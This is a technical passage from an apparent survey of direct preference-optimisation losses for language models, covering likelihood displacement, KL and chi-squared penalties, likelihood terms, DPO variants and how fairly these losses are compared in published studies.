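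Given the squeezing effect, a larger target margin $\gamma$ should concentrate the policy more, because SimPO keeps pushing down a rejected response, however unlikely, until the gap reaches the target. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that larger margins lower the average log-probability of preferred responses. SimPER should squeeze less, because its push on a response shrinks with the response's per-token probability.

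### What to log during training

The language models in these displacement experiments have at most 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. For a newer or larger model, a developer should measure displacement rather than assume it will be mild or severe.

Before training, a developer can compute the length-normalised CHES score for every pair, read the 50 or so highest-scoring pairs, and remove any duplicates and any pairs whose two responses are equally good.

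During training, a fixed probe set makes the measurements comparable. Ren and Sutherland used 500 training prompts and probed the model every 25 updates. A practical version has 250 training prompts and 250 held-out ones, each with five texts: the preferred response, the rejected response, a paraphrase of each, and an answer to a different prompt. Probing every 50 steps in one pass over 60,000 pairs, with a batch size of 128, adds roughly 6% to the compute of a reference-free run. At each probe, the developer should log:

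- the log-probability of each text, both in total and per token, as a change from the starting checkpoint;
- the same figure for the first 20 tokens alone, and for the token that ends the response;
- the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response;
- the average entropy of the next-token distribution on text the model has just generated;
- the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint.

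The probability of the first tokens needs to be measured separately because an average over the whole response hides changes in it. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that models are least certain at the start of a response and that differences in quality between preferred and rejected responses appear early. When they cut both responses in each pair to the length of the shorter one, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.9% to 24.7% for a Mistral base model. Cutting also removes differences in length, so the focus on early tokens may explain only part of the improvement.

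Developers have to estimate the divergence on text the policy has just generated, not on the dataset's responses. Those who trained without a reference can compute it afterwards from saved checkpoints.

Finally, the developer should generate answers to the same 100 or more prompts at each saved checkpoint and score them on qualities that training must not damage, such as refusal of unsafe requests, correctness on mathematics problems, freedom from repeated phrases, and length. These samples are the only direct test of whether displacement is harmless. The other measurements help to explain the results.

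| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred up, rejected down | Training works as intended | Continue, and keep sampling |
| Preferred down, paraphrases steady, samples good | Benign displacement | Continue, and probe more often |
| All probe texts down, most likely tokens up, entropy down | Squeezing | Look for repetition; use rejected responses from the policy itself |
| Preferred down, entropy and divergence both up | Drift towards text that was improbable at the start | Lower the learning rate |
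| Preferred and rejected both up | Entanglement, or the model is learning a style both share | Check samples for the unwanted behaviour |
| Refusals or correct answers down, whatever the loss does | Catastrophic displacement | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint and filter the pairs |

Entropy fell even in the healthy runs of Çağatan and Akgün's online experiments, so a fall is a warning only if the probe texts are also losing probability. The preferred response's log-probability can also fall harmlessly, as it did when Llama switched from "Yes" to "yes". A drop is a reason to read samples straight away, but a reason to change the loss only if the samples have got worse.

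## Limiting drift with divergence penalties, likelihood terms and margins

When samples get worse during preference training, a developer can stop earlier, lower the learning rate or change the loss. Adding a divergence penalty to the loss limits how much the whole distribution of responses changes, while adding a likelihood term helps keep the preferred response probable. Capping the margin stops the loss from widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once it is large enough, but the probabilities of both can still fall together.

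### Quality as a function of divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in RLHF by letting a fixed reward model stand in for human judges. They used its labels to train a second, imperfect reward model, then optimised policies against the second model and scored them with the first. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

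$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. The curve rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls, while the imperfect model's score keeps rising.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation across KL budgets for DPO, SLiC and IPO (a loss that caps the gap between the two responses) in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), Huang, Zhan and colleagues used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and its win rate peaked early, about halfway through the first pass over the data.

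A developer can plot this curve for any run by sampling from saved checkpoints, estimating the KL divergence on the samples and having a judge score them. The checkpoint at the peak is the one to keep. The KL value at the peak will probably differ for another model or dataset.

### Why the KL penalty fails on one-sided labels

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, so its distance from the reference depends on the fitted rewards as much as on $\beta$. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, Bradley–Terry gives a reward gap of $\log 4$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the best policy multiplies the odds between the two responses by $4^{10}$, about a million. If all annotators agree, the reward gap is infinite, and the best policy gives the rejected response zero probability for any $\beta$.

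Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this happens constantly with finite data. If the true preference is 80 to 20, a single label still looks unanimous, and three annotators would all pick the more popular response about half the time. They suggest that RLHF suffers less because, unlike DPO, it trains a separate reward model, which its developers regularise. The regularised model underfits unanimous labels, which keeps the rewards finite.

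Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. On the log-odds scale, going from 98% to 99% is worth about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%, and on the probability scale the two are worth the same. With the KL penalty kept, this leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

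The IPO loss is lowest when each pair's log-probability gap has grown by exactly $1/(2\beta)$ over the reference. With $\beta=0.1$ that is 5 units, a factor of about 150 in the probability ratio. If the gap grows beyond this target, IPO reduces it. DPO still gives a pair a weight of 0.1 after 22 units, and because that weight never reaches zero, it keeps widening the gap. Unlike IPO's target, SimPO's margin $\gamma$ is a minimum for the gap, with no upper limit.

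In the simplest case there are two responses, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and everyone prefers the first. DPO drives the first response's probability to 1 for every $\beta$. Under IPO, its optimal probability is $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 0.51 for $\beta=10$, 0.62 for $\beta=1$ and 0.99 for $\beta=0.1$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small policies over three responses for 18,000 steps. They did not train a language model, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about text quality.

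IPO constrains the policy less than its derivation suggests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not how far either has moved from the reference. In an example from the IPO paper's appendix, there are three possible responses and the data compare only the first two. With $\beta=0.5$, the loss is lowest when the first response is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33 satisfy this, and so do 0.0049, 0.0018 and 0.9933. The solution is unique only if the data cover every response the reference can produce, which no dataset of text does.

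### The chi-squared penalty for responses the data miss

Huang and colleagues try to solve the problem of missing coverage. They use an example with four possible responses, and the table shows the calculation for ten preference pairs and $\beta=0.1$. The chance that B and C appear in none of the ten pairs is about 12%. When this happens, the data cannot show which of them is good, and the fitted reward may rank them the wrong way round.

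| Response | Reference | True reward | Fitted reward | Best policy, KL penalty | Best policy, KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The KL-penalised policy puts almost all its probability on C, a response that nobody has evaluated. It also makes A less likely, although A is the better of the two responses in the data. The policy's average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy and 0.36 for the policy trained with the stronger penalty.

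The chi-squared divergence is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big],\qquad z=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Up to constants, the chi-squared divergence is the policy's average of $z$, the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, whereas the KL divergence is the policy's average of $\log z$. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as 1,000 in the chi-squared average and 6.9 in the KL average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a policy can multiply a response's probability by about 22,000 under a KL penalty and about 11 under a chi-squared penalty, up to constant factors.

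This divergence also has a statistical justification. A reward model fitted to responses from the reference policy is accurate on those responses, and its error on another policy's responses grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{1+D_{\chi^2}}$. The penalty therefore rises where the fitted rewards are less reliable.

Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one function in DPO. The implicit reward $\beta\log z$ becomes $\beta(z+\log z)$:

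$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w+\log z_w)-\beta(z_l+\log z_l)\big)\Big]$$

The method must keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, where the step from rewards to policies fails. It also clips the difference between the two rewards because $z$, a ratio of whole-response probabilities, can become very large.

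With $n$ preference pairs, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ in expected reward by at most about

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi^*}=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ bounds the difference between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage term $C^{\pi^*}$ depends only on the comparison policy, so the guarantee is meaningful against any policy that the data cover well. By contrast, DPO's bounds depend on the worst-covered policy the model can represent. The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference and a model that can represent the optimum. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities that are unknown in advance.

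A larger $\beta$ would repair most of the damage in the four-response example, where the KL-penalised policy reaches 0.33 at $\beta=0.5$. But the difference between the penalties grows with the size of the dataset. When the example is scaled to 10,000 pairs, DPO over-optimises at any $\beta$ below about 0.05. Chi-squared preference optimisation can use a $\beta$ as low as about 0.01 without over-optimising, which lets it learn more from the rewards that the data support.

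The summarisation experiment shows the same pattern. The table gives win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting (the top row), the difference is well within the error. The method helps when the settings are bad, so a developer who already tunes $\beta$ and stops at the right checkpoint should expect little from switching. The results also come from one small model on one task, which is thin evidence for a method whose theory is so general.

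The new function mainly stops probabilities from rising too far. When both responses in a pair have become much less likely than under the reference, $z$ is close to zero for both, so only the logarithm matters and the loss is almost exactly DPO's. The new function therefore can't be relied on to reverse a displacement that has already happened.

### Other divergences and the variety of outputs

The same substitution works for many f-divergence penalties. An f-divergence is the average of $f(z)$ under the reference policy, where $f$ is a convex function. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Reverse KL* that for many such functions, the reward equals $\beta f'(z)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Their method, f-DPO, replaces DPO's implicit reward with $\beta f'(z)$.

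The table shows the implicit reward, divided by $\beta$, for each choice when a response is 100 times less or more likely than under the reference. The values are shifted so that a response whose probability is unchanged scores zero.

| Penalty | Implicit reward divided by $\beta$ | 100 times less likely | 100 times more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL as in DPO ("reverse" KL) | $\log z$ | −4.6 | 4.6 |
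| Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ | $1-1/z$ | −99 | 0.99 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2z}{1+z}$ | −3.9 | 0.68 |
| KL plus chi-squared | $z-1+\log z$ | −5.6 | 104 |

When the reward is steep in a response's probability, a small change in that probability satisfies the preference data. With forward KL, the rejected response's probability only has to fall modestly, so training stops before the response disappears. With the chi-squared term, a modest rise in the preferred response's probability is enough.

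Developers choose among these penalties mostly by how varied they want the output to be. Reverse KL lets a policy concentrate on a few good answers and drop the rest with little penalty, while forward KL heavily penalises dropping any answer. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, f-DPO's alternatives give a better balance between quality and variety. The survey also describes a proposal by Slocum and colleagues to split the KL penalty into the policy's entropy and its cross-entropy with the reference, and weight them separately. This lets the developer increase variety without also loosening the policy's tie to the reference.

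With forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties, the reward levels off as a response becomes more likely. Raising the preferred response's probability therefore soon stops reducing the loss, while lowering the rejected response's probability still reduces it. If the two responses share much of their wording, this may cause displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely along with the rejected one.

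### Penalising divergence on the policy's own text

All the losses above compute their penalty from dataset responses. Song and colleagues, who proved that DPO can drift without limit on uncovered responses, proposed a hybrid that measures the drift where it occurs. Raheja and Pochhi write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

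The first term uses the fixed preference pairs, and the second uses responses that the policy generates during training. These responses need no labels, but generating them is slow, and the method loses much of the simplicity that makes people choose DPO.

How well the penalty limits drift depends on the reference. In iterative DPO, each round generates new pairs and uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change across rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama with 10% of the labels flipped. Plain iterative DPO improved until the second round and got worse in the third. They instead average the weights of all earlier checkpoints, in learned proportions, and use the result as the next reference. The final model beat the fine-tuned starting model in 68.4% of comparisons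 when the proportions were well spread, and in 63.0% when they collapsed onto a single checkpoint.

### Likelihood terms on the preferred response

A likelihood term adds supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response to the preference loss, as CPO and ORPO already do:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this loss in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write many solutions to each grade-school mathematics problem and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. After one round of training, the model solved 73.1% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 61.8% for DPO without the extra term. Such a term should help most in mathematics, because displacement is more likely to be harmful there.

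For a 300-token response with $\alpha=1$, the averaged likelihood term initially pushes each preferred token up much less than DPO does, with a coefficient of 0.003 against 0.05 for DPO with $\beta=0.1$. But DPO's coefficient shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, while the likelihood term's stays constant. Once the pair's weight has fallen to 0.01, DPO's coefficient is 0.001, about a third of the likelihood term's. The likelihood term therefore has most of its effect late in training, when preferred responses also tend to lose probability.

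Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) interpret the term theoretically in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. In their setup, an adversary picks, from the reward functions that fit the preference data reasonably well, the one that makes the policy score worst relative to a baseline policy. Training against this adversary reduces to the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on the baseline's responses. If the baseline is whatever wrote the preferred responses, this supervised loss is the likelihood term above.

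Huang and colleagues dispute how much this guarantees. The proof needs a convex set of policies, roughly one in which any mixture of two available policies is also available, and language models do not satisfy this. In their four-response example, the only available policies could be the one that favours B and the one that favours C. Averaged over responses from the reference, the supervised term is the same for both, so it cannot steer training away from the wrong one. This worst case does not contradict the gains in mathematics, but it shows that a likelihood term supports the probability of responses in the data without offering general protection against probability moving to untested text.

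The likelihood term also teaches the model to imitate the preferred responses, including their flaws, and weakens their contrast with the rejected ones.

### DPO-Positive: a penalty only for falling below the reference

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, wanted to hold up the preferred response without rewarding imitation. Their loss, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty inside the sigmoid:

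$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\lambda\max\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

If the preferred response is at least as likely under the policy as under the reference, the penalty is zero and the loss equals the DPO loss. In the example from the first section, the reference gave the preferred and rejected responses log-probabilities of −40 and −42. One policy gave −35 and −57, and another gave −60 and −82, with the same DPO loss. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$, the loss stays at 0.13 for the first policy, which raised the preferred response's log-probability. The second policy lowered it by 20, so its loss rises from 0.13 to 8.

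While DPO-Positive's penalty is active, the loss gradient weights the preferred response $1+\lambda$ times as heavily as the rejected one. With $\lambda=5$, a step then raises the preferred response's probability unless the inner product of the two responses' log-probability gradients is more than six times the squared norm of the preferred response's gradient. This suits pairs that differ in only a few tokens, such as two solutions to the same problem with one wrong digit, because their gradients overlap heavily and plain DPO tends to lower the probability of both.

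The penalty needs only one stored number per pair beyond the policy's own probabilities, so a developer could add it to a reference-free loss too. Like the likelihood term, it does not directly constrain responses outside the dataset. It also penalises every fall in probability, including one caused by a shift to an equally good paraphrase.

### DPO-Shift: weakening the push on the rejected response

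The alternative to lifting the preferred response is to press less hard on the rejected one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues' DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Yang and colleagues prove that the preferred response's log-probability after one step of their method differs from its value after a DPO step from the same point by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$. The inner product is usually positive, so the preferred response usually ends up more likely than after the DPO step. However, the gap between the implicit rewards is narrower than under DPO, and this narrowing also grows with $1-f$.

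A factor below 1 also penalises the policy for lowering both log-probabilities together. If both fall by $k$, DPO's loss stays the same, but here the quantity inside the sigmoid drops by $\beta(1-f)k$, which raises the loss. A factor above 1 instead rewards the policy for lowering both without limit. When Yang and colleagues tried $f=1.05$ on Llama 3 8B, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

With $f=0.95$, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. These correspond to per-token probabilities of 0.22 and 0.05. Answer quality barely differed, however. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded multi-turn conversations out of 10, $f=0.95$ scored 6.44 on Llama 3 8B and DPO scored 6.51, while both scored 6.88 on Qwen 2 7B. On Llama, the best fixed factor, 0.9, scored 6.74, but seven of the ten fixed factors scored below DPO. On Qwen, no fixed factor beat DPO, but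 raising the factor gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave the best score, 7.04.

DPO-Shift did better in a separate comparison in which the judge saw the dataset's preferred answer and was told to consider how closely each response matched it. That instruction favours a method designed to keep the preferred answer likely. Together, the results suggest that much of the displacement DPO causes on UltraFeedback is harmless, and that removing it improves chat answers only slightly.

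### SLIME: a floor under rejected tokens

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine several restraints in a loss without a reference. It has a likelihood term on the preferred response with weight 0.1, and two more terms. One keeps the rejected response's tokens from becoming too unlikely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{l}=0.1\;\mathbb{E}_{t\in y_l}\Big[\mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t)-1.25\big)^{2.5}\Big],\qquad \mathrm{softplus}(u)=\log(1+e^u)$$

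A rejected token adds 0.004 to this average at probability 0.9, 0.04 at 0.29 and 2.1 at 0.01. The reasoning is that rejected responses are mostly fluent and partly correct, so pushing their tokens' probabilities towards zero damages grammar and formatting that the model needs elsewhere.

The other term separates the pair, with $\Delta$ the gap between the two log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1.5-\Delta)\cdot\sigma(-2.5(\Delta-1))\big]$$

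It is zero once the gap reaches 1.5, and the sigmoid already weakens it from about 1. The paper's main text defines $\Delta$ with summed log-probabilities, but its appendix uses per-token averages. A gap of 1.5 in the sum is tiny for a long response, while the same gap in the average makes preferred tokens about 4.5 times as likely as rejected ones, well beyond SimPO's usual target.

With averages, the floor can outweigh the separating term on unlikely tokens. When the two responses start level, the separating term pushes each rejected token down with a strength of 1.19 divided by the response's length. On a token with probability 0.01, the floor pushes up with a strength of 1.51 divided by the same length. Training therefore makes any rejected token with a probability below about 0.016 more likely, including tokens that are unlikely because they are wrong.

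Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three small models on a third of UltraFeedback, then trained them on the rest with each preference loss. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
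| Qwen3 4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME scores highest in five of the six rows, and DPO scores highest in the other, Arena-Hard with Llama. On Qwen3, SLIME's MT-Bench score only returns to the model's 5.95 from before fine-tuning. Removing the likelihood term lowered Gemma's score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21. The score fell to 5.74 without the floor and to 5.90 without the hard cut-off at 1.5.

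The baseline comparison is weak because DPO ran with $\beta=0.1$ and SimPO with a margin setting of 0.2 for every model, although both losses need tuning. SimPO's result of 0.7 on Gemma looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. Each training run used a single random seed, and the paper doesn't report the likelihoods of the preferred or rejected responses, which the added terms are supposed to protect. The likelihood term is the part to try first, since it accounts for most of the gain and adds one setting, while the full loss adds at least seven.

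### Whether staying close prevents forgetting

A developer may also want to limit drift to keep abilities unrelated to the preference data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well divergence predicts this kind of forgetting. They used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, each with many settings, to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on general benchmarks. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

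The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ with $\pi_0$ the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to it explained 96% of the variance in forgetting on a toy image task and 71% for the language model. On the toy task, supervised training on answers constructed to solve the task with the least possible divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on the divergence rather than on the algorithm itself.

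It is surprising that divergence on new-task prompts is informative about old tasks, since a policy could in principle stay fixed on one set of prompts and change completely on another. The link must come from the shared weights, so it may be weaker for a different model or kind of data.

Shenfeld and colleagues included SimPO in their comparison as a method that learns from fixed data and uses negative examples. It caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A simple reinforcement learning method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as one that also trained on the incorrect ones. Training on the policy's own samples reduced forgetting, while pushing down bad responses made little difference. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) similarly attribute the lower forgetting under reinforcement learning to its use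 of fresh samples rather than its KL penalty.

For offline preference losses, this is a reason to measure divergence, but it is weak evidence that a penalty in the loss will preserve other abilities. DPO's penalty comes from reverse KL and acts only on dataset responses, while the measure that predicts forgetting is forward KL averaged over the starting model's responses. None of these studies varied $\beta$ in DPO or added a likelihood term to see whether forgetting fell. Meng and colleagues' SimPO runs on Llama 3 give clearer support for lowering the learning rate.

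Forward KL takes little compute to track. The developer samples responses from the starting model once, stores them with their log-probabilities, and at each checkpoint computes how much less likely the policy makes them, without generating new ones. A sensible prompt set has a few hundred prompts from the training data and as many from unrelated tasks, with results reported separately for each group.

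Forward KL should not replace reverse KL, because each can stay small under a kind of drift that makes the other large. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to gibberish that had a log-probability of −100 under the starting model, and keeps the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. Forward KL rises by only 0.1, while reverse KL rises by almost 10. If the policy instead stops producing one of the starting model's usual kinds of answer, forward KL can become very large while reverse KL stays small.

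### Matching the remedy to the symptom

| Symptom | Remedy to try | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gap keeps widening on pairs with a single label | IPO, or a larger $\beta$ | One target for every pair; both responses can still fall |
| Judged quality peaks, then falls as KL grows | Keep the checkpoint at the peak; then try the chi-squared penalty | Requires sampling and judging; the penalty's evidence is one 1B model |
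| KL on generated text keeps rising | KL penalty on fresh samples, as in HyPO | Generation during training, and a reference in memory |
| Later rounds of iterative DPO get worse | Fixed or averaged reference | Less freedom to improve; tested on a 3B model |
| Correct solutions become less likely | Likelihood term | Imitates flaws in preferred responses; weaker contrast |
| Preferred response falls when pairs differ by a few tokens | DPO-Positive | One more weight to tune; also penalises harmless rewording |
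| Both responses fall, and samples are slightly worse | DPO-Shift with $f$ between 0.8 and 0.95 | Narrower reward gap; small and inconsistent gains |
| Fluency or formatting breaks down | Rejected responses from the policy itself; then SLIME's floor | The floor also raises tokens that are wrong; many settings |
| Answers become too alike | Forward KL or Jensen–Shannon in f-DPO | May lower preferred responses along with rejected ones |
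| Unrelated abilities decline | Lower learning rate; train on the policy's own samples | Slower progress; generating and labelling new data |

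## Judging whether one preference loss beats another

A published ranking of preference losses depends on the losses themselves, but also on how thoroughly the researchers tuned each one, which preference pairs they trained on and what they measured. Studies have ranked DPO, SimPO and ORPO in different orders, sometimes on the same benchmark.

### SimPO's lead in 2024

The best-known ranking comes from Meng and colleagues, who trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with each loss. The first two columns are AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Arena-Hard uses an automatic judge on 500 technical queries and does not correct for length.

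| Loss | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 68.7 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 49.8 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 32.2 | 28.8 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 27.4 | 25.8 | 64.6 |

Judged by the first column alone, SimPO is clearly the best, and CPO and ORPO barely improve on the starting model. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals of SimPO and DPO overlap. The order nearly reverses on GSM8K, the mathematics test, where SimPO and DPO lose 18 to 19 points while CPO and ORPO keep most of the starting model's ability.

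The likelihood term in CPO and ORPO probably explains much of this pattern. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO, using better-labelled pairs, SimPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4% and its GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. The gap between SimPO and ORPO is therefore largely due to the likelihood term, and is weak evidence on whether average log-probabilities work better than odds.

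Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines, including a separate learning rate for each loss, which many papers don't do. But their searches were unequal, since trying every listed combination takes 48 runs for SimPO and 12 for DPO. A larger search is more likely to find a high score by chance. If all settings were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of 48 would beat the average by about 1.8 points and the best of 12 by about 1.3. That difference of about half a point is too small to explain a lead of 4.4 points. A version of DPO with a length penalty also had 48 combinations and reached only 41.1%. A more serious problem is that a small search can miss the settings where a loss works best.

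### Putting the losses through the same training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses under one procedure. They fine-tuned a base model on example answers, then trained it on preference pairs with each loss, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and usually three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

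The one-stage designs of ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) did not fit this procedure. Like ORPO, ASFT uses odds, but it scores each response separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested whether the one-stage design helps, using Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting point | Likelihood term in the loss | ORPO | ASFT |
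|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | yes | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | yes | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | no | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 from the same checkpoint. A separate fine-tuning stage helped ORPO only when the likelihood term was removed from the loss, and ORPO then caught up with DPO. Meng and colleagues had run ORPO with the middle row's configuration, the worst of the three. The size of the effect is uncertain, because ORPO's best learning rate in that row was the highest one tried, and a higher one might have done better.

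They then multiplied the log-odds by a tunable $\beta$. The best value of $\beta$ raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT, compared with $\beta=1$. From here on, they use "ORPO" to mean the odds term alone with a scaling parameter, so their ORPO results don't apply to the loss that training libraries usually implement under that name.

The chat scores in the main comparison are for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the average percentage of correct answers for Qwen 2.5 14B on six mathematics benchmarks, which are scored without a judge.

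| Loss | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, modified | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT, modified | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

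The order among the first four losses largely disappears once their scores are corrected for length. The corrected scores span 1.4 points, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.8. But ORPO's raw win rate is nearly 5 points above DPO's.

The gap between the top four and the bottom four remains. The top four are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues class the others as pointwise losses, which separately raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's, though Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term. They attribute the gap to differences between prompts. A rejected response to an easy prompt may be better than the preferred response to a hard one, yet a pointwise loss treats the first as bad and the second as good. A pairwise loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so whatever they share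 cancels out.

This gap also depends on the model and the task. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, all eight losses scored between 10.3 and 11.4 on AlpacaEval 2. On a Reddit summarisation task, seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, leaving almost no room for a difference to show.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that whether a loss is pairwise matters more than how it scores a response, but their results support this only for the popular scores. A pairwise loss with the forward-KL score from f-DPO averaged 28.4 on the mathematics tests with a 14B model, 4.4 points below DPO and below all four pointwise losses in the table.

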